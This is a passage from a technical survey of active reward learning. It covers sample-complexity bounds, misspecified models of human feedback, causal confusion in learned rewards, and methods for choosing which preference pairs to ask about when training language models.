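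The same quantity, $\Gamma$, limits how fast a posterior can concentrate on the true best policy. After $t$ episodes, the posterior probability that this policy is not optimal can't shrink faster than roughly $e^{-\Gamma t}$. Kone and Jamieson prove that PIPS achieves this rate, and that the number of episodes it needs matches the lower bound as $\delta$ approaches zero.

For example, if $\Gamma$ is 0.01, the agent needs at least 212 episodes for a 5% chance of error and 442 for a 0.5% chance, so making an error ten times less likely only about doubles the number of episodes. PAC-EIG's bound is proportional to $1/\delta$, so the same change multiplies it by ten. The posterior odds between two well-separated hypotheses also change exponentially with the number of demonstrations, which suggests that much of the difference arises because PAC-EIG's proof gives a loose bound.

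PIPS observes a numerical reward after every action, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, instead of querying an expert, so the result doesn't carry over to comparisons or demonstrations. The theorem also requires finite tables of states and actions and a unique optimal policy, which a single jail cell where all actions are equally good would rule out. Because the match holds only in the limit of very small $\delta$, the theorem gives no useful count for an agent that would accept a 5% or 10% risk. Kone and Jamieson list this as an open problem.

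### Beyond the theorems

Kirschner and colleagues extend their bounds to any non-linear reward function that a known kernel can represent with bounded complexity, which covers the functions usually modelled with a Gaussian process. But the kernel has to stay fixed, and a neural network's features change as it trains. The agent also has only an approximate posterior over the network's weights. No theorem discussed here covers that case, and an overconfident network could meet the PAC condition long before its policy was reliable.

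A wrong model of the expert can also make the guarantee fail, even in a tiny problem. Suppose the warehouse robot assumes $\beta = 4$, but the expert's true $\beta$ is 1. After one observed choice at the dock, the robot's posterior puts at least 95% probability on one value for the bay, which meets the PAC condition with $\delta = 0.1$, but the robot's conclusion is wrong about 30% of the time.

The proofs also assume that the agent can plan exactly. PAC-EIG needs the true $Q^*$ for every reward function it samples, and RAGE has to list every item. PIPS stops when it finds no challenger in a set number of draws. When the states can be listed in a table, it can check each draw exactly. If a neural network had to search for a better policy, the agent would mistake a failed search for proof that none exists and stop too early.

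## What if people do not answer as the model assumes?

An expert who makes random mistakes slows the agent's learning, but the agent can still find the right reward function if its answer model assumes the correct error rate. If the answer model is wrong, the agent can become confident in a wrong reward function. It is then unlikely to ask the questions that would reveal the error, because it scores questions using the same mistaken posterior.

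Suppose the loading bay is worth 9, and the warehouse robot gives 6 and 9 equal probability. It asks the expert to compare "shuttle" with "stay". The expert's temperature is 1, so 27% of the answers are mistakes, and the first two answers are both wrong about one time in 14. The table compares a robot that uses the correct temperature with one that assumes 0.25, which implies mistakes in only 2% of answers.

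| Answers so far | Belief in 6, temperature 1 | Information from asking again | Belief in 6, temperature 0.25 | Information from asking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.16 bits | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |
| One mistake | 0.73 | 0.13 bits | 0.98 | 0.09 bits |
| Two mistakes | 0.88 | 0.07 bits | 0.9997 | 0.002 bits |

After the expert makes two mistakes, the robot with the right temperature would still learn something by asking again. The overconfident robot expects to learn almost nothing, so it moves on to other questions. More answers would have corrected it, since this expert is right more often than wrong.

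In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed rationality coefficient $\beta$ (the inverse of the temperature) rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains a best fit whatever $\beta$ the agent assumes. In their gridworld simulations, overestimating $\beta$ did much more harm than underestimating it, so they advise designers to err on the low side.

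Systematic errors are worse because more answers don't average them out. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A robot that assumes the person plans well concludes that the two rewards are about equally good. In the paper's experiments, assuming the wrong kind of person did far more harm than the person having one kind of irrationality rather than another. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the robot is so wrong about the person's options that it updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

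Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) argue in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the answer model usually do limited damage. They study learning from demonstrations, where the learner picks the single best-fitting reward function. With continuous actions, an expert can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still give demonstrations that lead to a very wrong reward. But this expert has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice. If the log-probabilities of both the real and the assumed behaviour curve downwards in the reward parameters, with curvature at least $c$, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most $2/c$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and assumed behaviour. A better model of the expert then gives a tighter bound. However, the curvature condition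 fails even in some simple navigation problems.

### Judging a clip by its mistakes

The usual answer models assume that people compare clips by the rewards collected within them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return. They propose that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour, which they call its regret:

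$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Each term is the return lost by taking action $a_t$ instead of the best one. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is a logistic function of $\text{regret}(\xi_2) - \text{regret}(\xi_1)$.

For example, suppose every step has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards a goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50% chance of either answer. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first 98% of the time. The models' predictions can also differ when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that wins gives a high partial return, but it still has regret because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

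Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online, who learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 by 10 grid and then compared short clips of the van. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They measured each model's average log loss, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores correspond to giving the actual answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, so neither model predicted people very well. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because people could also answer "same".

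The difference mattered most with few answers. With about 18 to 90, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, while both models always did with larger sets. The researchers had taught participants the true reward function, so we don't know how well the result holds for people with preferences of their own. As with demonstrations, the agent also has to compute optimal values for every reward function it considers.

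The warehouse robot shows what can go wrong when a person judges by regret and the agent assumes partial return. Its most informative question so far was whether "bay, dock, bay" is better than three steps in the workshop. If the bay is worth 9, neither clip contains a mistake, so the person has no preference and picks at random. The robot still changes its odds by a factor of 20 after each answer. After any odd number of answers, it is at least 95% sure of one value, and that value is wrong half the time.

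On another question, more answers make the robot more confident in the wrong value. Suppose the bay is worth 6, and the robot asks whether "dock, bay" is better than two steps in the workshop. Driving to the bay has a regret of only 0.75, so the person prefers that clip 32% of the time. The robot expects this less than 1% of the time if the bay is worth 6, and 12% of the time if it is worth 9. Each answer for "dock, bay" multiplies the odds in favour of 9 by 18, while each answer for the workshop divides them by 1.13. After ten answers, three of them for "dock, bay", the robot puts the odds at about 2,400 to 1 in favour of 9.

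A more flexible reward model can avoid much of this harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent that assumes partial return when the answers follow regret learns the optimal advantage function, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, instead of the reward. If it learns this function exactly and uses it as a reward, the optimal policies stay the same, because the best action in each state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one. The differences in return between policies also stay the same, so IDRL could still compare its candidates correctly. But the reward model has to score actions as well as states. The warehouse robot's model scores only states, so it treats the person's judgement of a decision as a judgement of the bay's value.

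The agent learns the advantage function only approximately, and it can't tell from comparisons of equal-length clips whether a constant has been added to the function. If the errors give some loop of states a positive total, the agent can circle forever instead of finishing its task. If every loop has a negative total, it may finish a task that it should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, using the learned function as a reward performed differently from taking the highest-scoring action in only 75. The sign of the best loop's total predicted which did better in 73 of those. Including steps after the end of the task, with a reward fixed at 0, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Knox and colleagues conclude that assuming partial return is usually not ruinous, which may explain why that assumption has worked so well. All the answers in this second paper were simulated.

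### Rewards that fit the answers for the wrong reason

Even with accurate answers, an agent can learn a reward that depends on the wrong features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons in each of three robot-arm tasks. They then tested the models on new comparisons and trained policies on the learned rewards.

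| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded closeness. Both rewards increase as the spoon nears the mouth from the front, but the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The reaching arm learned to spin, because speed had correlated slightly with reward in the training clips. The learned rewards were higher for these failed policies than for the good ones, so poor policy training wasn't the cause.

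Mistaken answers made the results worse, sometimes without lowering accuracy on new comparisons. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the confusion involved the spoon's position, which is relevant.

This problem is in some ways an argument for choosing questions actively. A good posterior would include both explanations of the feeding clips, and a candidate policy trained on the wrong one would put the spoon behind the head. IDRL could then ask the expert about that behaviour. But if the reward model is a network whose samples all make the same mistake, no candidate policy reveals the other explanation. Tien and colleagues also added comparisons of the newest policy's behaviour over 50 rounds, and the policies still did badly. They chose these clips because they were recent, without considering uncertainty,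 so the result is stronger evidence against relying on recent behaviour than against comparing rival policies.

### Features that the teacher neglects

Merker and colleagues address the neglect of features in two ways. First, they use the informed prior described earlier, which is flat for neglected features, so information gain favours pairs of trajectories that differ in those features. Second, the robot attaches an explanation to each question that names the neglected features and asks the person to focus on them. When the robot interprets the answer, it sets the rationality coefficient of every other feature to zero, so the explanation encourages people to answer as the model assumes.

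They tested this on two simulated tasks with a seven-jointed arm. In one, the arm carries a utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack; in the other, a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and a simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest.

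The informed prior beat standard active preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over all 20 combinations of neglected features. The largest gain was the 30.8% mentioned earlier, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. The informed prior also beat a method that aimed its questions at the neglected features but kept the uncorrected belief.

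In simulation, when the teacher had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers taught the robot about that feature without showing how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

In the user study, which used the coffee task, twelve people answered ten questions in each of two versions, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, people didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations,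 and some wanted to balance the features themselves.

These effects are large for a study of twelve people, but the robot's task was easier than it would be in a home. The researchers told participants the four objectives, simulated the demonstrations and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulated experiments, where the robot had to infer this list, it sometimes classed a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded useful evidence about it.

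### When the questions themselves add to the error

A wrong model also affects which questions the agent asks. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and an agent fits a straight line. To maximise information gain, the agent measures at the two ends, because those measurements determine the line most precisely. The line through the ends has a mean squared error of 1/30, six times that of the best line. The agent would approach the best line if it measured at random points instead. If the truth were a straight line, measuring at the ends would do no harm.

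Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in simulated preference learning, in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. Their learner asked simulated people whether they would accept various gambles, and assumed that they maximise expected utility. When this was true, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random, and to the same final accuracy. When the simulated people instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better, the learner ended up predicting their answers worse with information gain than with random questions. The bias generally grew with the error in the model. Assuming noisier choices reduced it.

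Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, give a bound that helps explain this. It multiplies the squared error of the best available model by the largest ratio of how often a situation occurs in use to how often it occurs in the training data. If a situation makes up 30% of use but only 3% of questions, the factor is at least 10. They added a term to information gain that favours representative questions, which improved predictions in a regression test with a wrong model. In two of their three tests, however, the method that predicted best chose the least representative questions, because it also favoured data that would offset the model's error. None of these tests involved learning a reward.

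No published experiment appears to test whether focusing questions on a few policies makes this bias worse, and there are arguments both ways. IDRL's questions concern states that good policies visit, so they may represent the final policy's behaviour better than questions about the whole reward. Errors that affect two candidate policies equally also cancel when IDRL compares them.

If the robot's model of how people answer is wrong, the best policy can drop out of the candidates. After the two mistakes in the first table, five Thompson draws include "shuttle" 47% of the time if the robot assumes the right temperature, but only about once in 600 rounds if it assumes 0.25. Without "shuttle" among the candidates, every question scores zero. A rule that seeks information about the whole reward would still give the question a small positive score, and might ask about the bay for some other reason.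 IDRL therefore seems more vulnerable than such a rule to errors that eliminate a policy early, but less vulnerable to errors about rewards that don't affect the choice.

### Noise levels, random questions and held-out answers

An agent can learn how noisy a person is. Ghosal and colleagues ask people to give feedback as if they had a known reward function, collect five responses for each of four such functions, and choose the $\beta$ that best fits the responses. Because the reward is known, its scale can be separated from the temperature, which comparisons alone don't allow. The fitted value helped even when people had systematic biases, because it stopped the agent from trusting each answer too much. It also affects which type of feedback the agent should request, since comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very noisy but less informative when people are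 reliable.

However, adjusting the noise level can't correct an answer model that has the wrong form. In the "dock, bay" example, the model predicts that the person will choose that clip 32% of the time if the bay is worth 6 and the temperature is 6.7, or if the bay is worth 9 and the temperature is 2.7. Allowing for more noise would stop the robot from becoming certain of the wrong value, but it wouldn't show which value is right.

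Some statisticians instead change how the agent updates its beliefs. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the ordinary Bayesian update for cases where no parameter value reproduces the real data. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives a modified posterior from the aim of doing as well as possible in the worst case, and uses the same aim to choose the experiment.

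Sloman and colleagues recommend mixing in some random questions, which limits the bias that comes from choosing questions. If the agent draws a fifth of its questions from the situations in which it will use the reward, the factor in Tang and colleagues' bound can't exceed 5. But it is hard to know those situations in advance, because they depend on the policy the agent ends up with. In the feeding task, for example, random clips of spoons approaching from the front would not have revealed the error.

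Random questions can also test the answer model. The agent predicts each answer before updating on it and records whether the prediction was right, so it can still learn from every answer. Suppose it expects to be right 90% of the time but gets only 21 of 30 predictions right. If its model were correct, it would get 21 or fewer right in only about 1 in 500 such runs. The agent should then raise its assumed temperature or consider a different answer model.

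Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Tien and colleagues' reward models predicted over 90% of new answers correctly, but the policies trained on them still failed. The test did not detect the problem because its clips came from the same source as the training clips. Some test questions should therefore show what the newly trained policy does, especially where it behaves in ways the expert has never seen.

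## Does the approach work for language models?

Choosing questions by uncertainty has greatly reduced the number of answers needed to train a language model in some experiments, but in others it has done no better than choosing at random. The results differ partly because developers use the answers in different ways.

For a language model, the prompt $x$ is the situation and the possible responses are the options. The language model itself is the policy, since it gives each response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A query shows the expert one prompt with two responses and asks which is better. A policy's return is the average reward of its responses:

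$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

The experiments treat each prompt separately, so a response has no effect on which prompt comes next. The agent therefore doesn't have to plan ahead, and the best policy gives the highest-reward response to every prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, describe this setup as a contextual dueling bandit, where the prompt is the context and each comparison is a duel.

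### Double Thompson sampling

The closest counterpart to comparing plausibly optimal policies is double Thompson sampling, which compares two responses that could each be the best. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used it as follows:

1. Have the language model write 100 responses to a prompt.
2. Draw a reward function from the posterior and take the response it scores highest.
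3. Draw another reward function and take the response that one scores highest.
4. If both draws give the same response, repeat step 3. After 30 failed attempts, pick the second response at random.
5. Ask the expert to compare the two.

The agent draws reward functions from an epistemic neural network, a reward model with an extra input called the epistemic index, by picking an index at random. In this experiment, the index selected one of ten small networks, called heads, on top of a frozen language model. A penalty pulled each head towards its own random starting weights, which kept the heads different.

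Suppose an agent has four responses to a prompt, and its heads give them rewards in these ranges:

| Response | Lowest plausible reward | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −2 | 0 |

Only responses A and B can be the best, so double Thompson sampling compares them. A rule called infomax instead compares C and D, because it picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain. The chance that C beats D could be anywhere from 38% to 97%, while the chance that A beats B is between 40% and 69%.

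Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the two rules with choosing pairs at random and with a rule that favours responses with high predicted rewards but ignores uncertainty. The language model was Gemini Nano, and a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human rater. The simulated rater was noisy and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average, so it picked the response with the higher score from the reward model in at most about 74% of cases.

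Double Thompson sampling did best, needing only about 3,000 answers to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this may be because it keeps choosing questions about responses already known to be poor. Lindner and colleagues make the same argument against learning the whole reward.

To answer a prompt, the agent generated 100 responses with the original language model and picked the one with the highest predicted reward. The experiment did not train the language model itself, so the agent could never give a response that the model was very unlikely to write.

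### Under 20,000 answers instead of 200,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, removed that limit by training the language model as the answers came in. They used Gemma, a Google model with nine billion parameters, and compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Collect all the answers, fit a reward model, then train the language model |
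| Periodic | The latest model, replaced every 25,600 answers | Retrain both models from their starting points on all the answers so far |
| Online | The current model | Update both models after every 64 answers |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model | As in the online algorithm, with an added model of uncertainty that chooses the pairs |

The uncertainty model is an epistemic neural network with 100 heads, which together add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random starting weights and one that is trained on the answers. Where there are many answers, the trained network can learn to correct for the random one. Where there are few, the random networks keep the heads' outputs different from each other.

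For each prompt, the agent writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. Each head predicts the chance that the expert will prefer the first response in each pair, and the agent asks about the pair whose predictions have the largest variance across heads. This rule is infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Despite the algorithm's name, the rule does not weigh information against regret, unlike Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling.

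In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a remark about water in food as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the expert's answer would help determine the correct response.

With fewer than 20,000 answers, information-directed exploration matched the offline algorithm's performance with 200,000. Better questions explain only part of this tenfold reduction, because the two algorithms also train differently. Even when asking about random pairs, the online algorithm did much better than the offline one. It depended on what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number added to every training signal, and its performance eventually collapsed without the nudge.

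The tenfold figure compares the full method with offline training. The gap between information-directed exploration and the online algorithm is a better measure of what uncertainty adds, and the paper's curves show a clear advantage for information-directed exploration.

The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with a million answers doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

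$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each algorithm's win rate $w$ after $n$ answers, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. They had 200,000 training prompts, so a billion answers is 5,000 times beyond the data. The result is very sensitive to $b$. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 answers to 1,000 times at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for the offline algorithm. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million would be about 230 times.

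In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback answered all the questions instead of people. Asghari and colleagues chose a model much larger than Gemma so that its preferences would be hard to learn, as human preferences are. But the same reward model also judged the responses used to calculate the final win rates, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the trained language model's responses to the same extent.

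None of the four algorithms uses double Thompson sampling, so we don't know whether infomax is now the better rule. Infomax may have done well here because its candidates came from a model that kept improving. In the 2024 experiments, the candidates always came from the original model, so infomax could keep finding poor responses to ask about.

### The most informative pair may be a poor training pair

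By contrast, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that training sets built with infomax or double Thompson sampling produced worse language models than random pairs did.

For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 models of very different sizes wrote a response, and each rule picked two to compare. A large language model acted as the judge. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of comparisons and, separately, a reward model. They tested nine rules, including two new ones that look for a large gap in quality:

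- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws one set of plausible rewards and takes the best response, then draws another and takes the worst.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair in which one response could beat the other by the most, using the top of the first response's plausible range and the bottom of the second's.

In the four-response example, DeltaUCB compares A with D, and DRTS does so about three times in four.

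The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The language-model scores are averages over four benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for language models and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 0.036 | 0.287 |
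| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small model of the same family | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Infomax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its strongest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
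| DRTS | A plausible best and a plausible worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule were better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by any of the three bandit rules (infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB). This is the basis for the claim that one sixth of the data is enough. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full set without active selection. Both reductions apply only to the number of comparisons, since all 30 models still had to write a response to every prompt, which takes a lot of computation.

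The size of the gap seems to matter more than the uncertainty estimates, since MaxMin and DeltaQwen both did far better than random without using such estimates. DeltaQwen doesn't need a judge, because it treats the larger model's response as better. It had the highest average for language models, though mostly because of one benchmark. It also produced by far the worst reward model and did badly with two other training methods. DRTS and DeltaUCB worked well in all these tests, and unlike MaxMin, they need a judgement on only two responses per prompt.

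The training method helps explain why informative pairs did so badly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

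where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ controls how far training moves away from it. This makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose the true rewards of A, B and D are the midpoints of their ranges, 2.1, 1.9 and −1. A Bradley-Terry expert with a temperature of 1 prefers B to A 45% of the time, so almost half the answers would train the model to favour the worse response. The expert prefers A to D 96% of the time. The reward model already predicted that answer, so it gains almost no information from it. But the language model trained with DPO learns only from the comparisons, so it still has to learn that A is better than D.

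One solution, used by Asghari and colleagues, is to ask the expert about some pairs of responses and train the language model on others. The expert's answers to the most uncertain comparisons train only the reward model. The reward model then supplies the signals for training the language model, mostly on pairs of responses with high and low predicted rewards. This may be why infomax worked well for them but not in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where each pair served both purposes. IDRL also separates the two purposes, since it trains its final policy on the learned reward. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* results are therefore stronger evidence against training directly on the questions chosen as most informative than against IDRL.

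But this explanation doesn't account for the results with the reward models. Infomax should have done well there, but it was only about as good as random, and DeltaUCB did better. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random. Melikidze and colleagues drew each response's score separately from its plausible range, while the 2024 version drew a whole reward function, so the two tests of double Thompson sampling are not quite equivalent.

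Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead recommend asking about near-ties, because they want the reward model to predict the better response in every pair. If the agent is already certain which response is better, another answer can't improve that prediction, even if the agent is unsure how much better the response is. Their ideal choice of questions minimises the largest ratio of uncertainty to true difference in reward, much as in the lower bound by Fiez and colleagues. On real and synthetic preference data, their methods learned from fewer labels than existing methods did. But their goal treats all wrongly ordered pairs as equally bad, even though a policy loses very little return by choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses.

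### A top response and an uncertain rival

Liu and colleagues combine Thompson sampling with uncertainty in a method called SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment). The first response is the favourite of a randomly drawn head. The second depends on who is answering:

- If real users see the responses, the agent draws another head and shows its favourite too, so that both responses are likely to be good.
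- If paid raters answer, the agent picks the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain, even if it may be poor.

In the example, the agent would compare A with B for users, which corresponds to minimising cumulative regret. For paid raters, it would usually compare A with C, which corresponds to minimising simple regret.

The researchers tested SEA on models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, which learned to summarise Reddit posts. The answers came from a reward model. SEA needed between a half and a fifth as many answers as an online method that used random pairs. Both methods update the language model as they go, so this comparison isolates the value of active questions better than a comparison with offline training. But SEA also trains the language model on comparisons labelled by its own heads, which accounts for part of the gain.

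A further test compared three ways of choosing pairs of responses. Showing two likely favourites gave the best responses during training but the weakest final model. Liu and colleagues explain that two similarly good responses give the agent less new information and a weaker training signal. Asking about the most uncertain pair gave the worst responses during training but a better final model. The mixed rule for paid raters produced the best final model.

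### An exploration bonus in place of a choice of questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't select pairs at all. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus to the training objective for comparisons unlike those it has already seen. If $\psi$ is the difference between the features of two responses, the bonus depends on

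$$b = \gamma_t \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons, $\lambda$ is a small regularising constant and $\gamma_t$ sets the scale. With one feature, $\lambda = 1$ and $\psi = 1$, three past comparisons halve $b$ if $\gamma_t$ stays the same. The aim is to stop the model from abandoning a kind of response after only a few unfavourable answers.

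The gains were modest. After three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DEPO's win rate on prompts like those in training was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary DPO and 73.2% for the best competing bonus. A different model solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty programming problems with DEPO and 14.5% with DPO. Tests, rather than a reward model, determined whether each program was correct.

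### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an older rule called active preference learning (APL). APL picks the prompts where the language model's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, APL gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of asking and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

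APL did help preserve the models' general abilities. Training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on random pairs sometimes badly damaged these abilities, lowering its benchmark scores by about 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges. With APL, the scores barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for two other models.

The pool of responses probably explains why APL failed while DRTS and DeltaUCB, which also look for large gaps, did so well. Oh and colleagues took all the candidates from the model they were training, so even the largest gap may have been small. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models, the largest over a thousand times the size of the smallest. APL also relies on the trained model's own probabilities to estimate the gap. Liu and colleagues found that APL's advantage over random pairs shrank as models grew, from a clear gain at 1 billion parameters to almost none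 at 6.9 billion.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their result doesn't rule out gains from better uncertainty estimates. But there is some evidence of the same problem elsewhere. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a few expert judgements to improve an automatic grader, and the method of selecting examples made no difference to how well the grader matched the expert. Gleave and Irving had also found no gain from choosing summaries by disagreement.

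### How this differs from IDRL

None of these methods keeps an explicit set of rival policies, but each head of an epistemic neural network implies a policy that answers every prompt with the response that head scores highest. The agent can find this response by scoring the candidates, so it never has to train these policies. This avoids the part of IDRL that takes the most compute, but the agent can only compare responses that the language model generated.

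The methods also choose a pair for one prompt at a time, while IDRL would consider the difference in return between policies across all prompts. Suppose we don't know whether users like short answers, which matters for every prompt, or which chess notation they prefer, which matters for one prompt in a thousand. If both preferences affect the reward of a response equally, length counts a thousand times as much in the difference in return, so IDRL would ask about length, even on a chess prompt. Double Thompson sampling might ask about notation there, because it only tries to find the best response to that prompt.

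This wastes few questions if prompts arrive at random, since chess rarely comes up. It could waste many more if the agent also picks the prompts by uncertainty, because it often knows least about rare topics. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes several methods that choose prompts as well as responses, including one that balances uncertainty against prompt diversity. Choosing diverse prompts doesn't solve this problem, because it can favour rare topics too. The agent would also have to account for how often each kind of prompt occurs.

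Choosing prompt by prompt is harder to justify in a long conversation or when a language model acts as an agent, because each response then affects what happens next. A clarifying question may be a poor answer on its own but lead to a much better one later. For these cases, Asghari and colleagues suggest adding a model that predicts future rewards, but they have not tested it. The goal would again be to learn about the return of a whole policy, as in IDRL.
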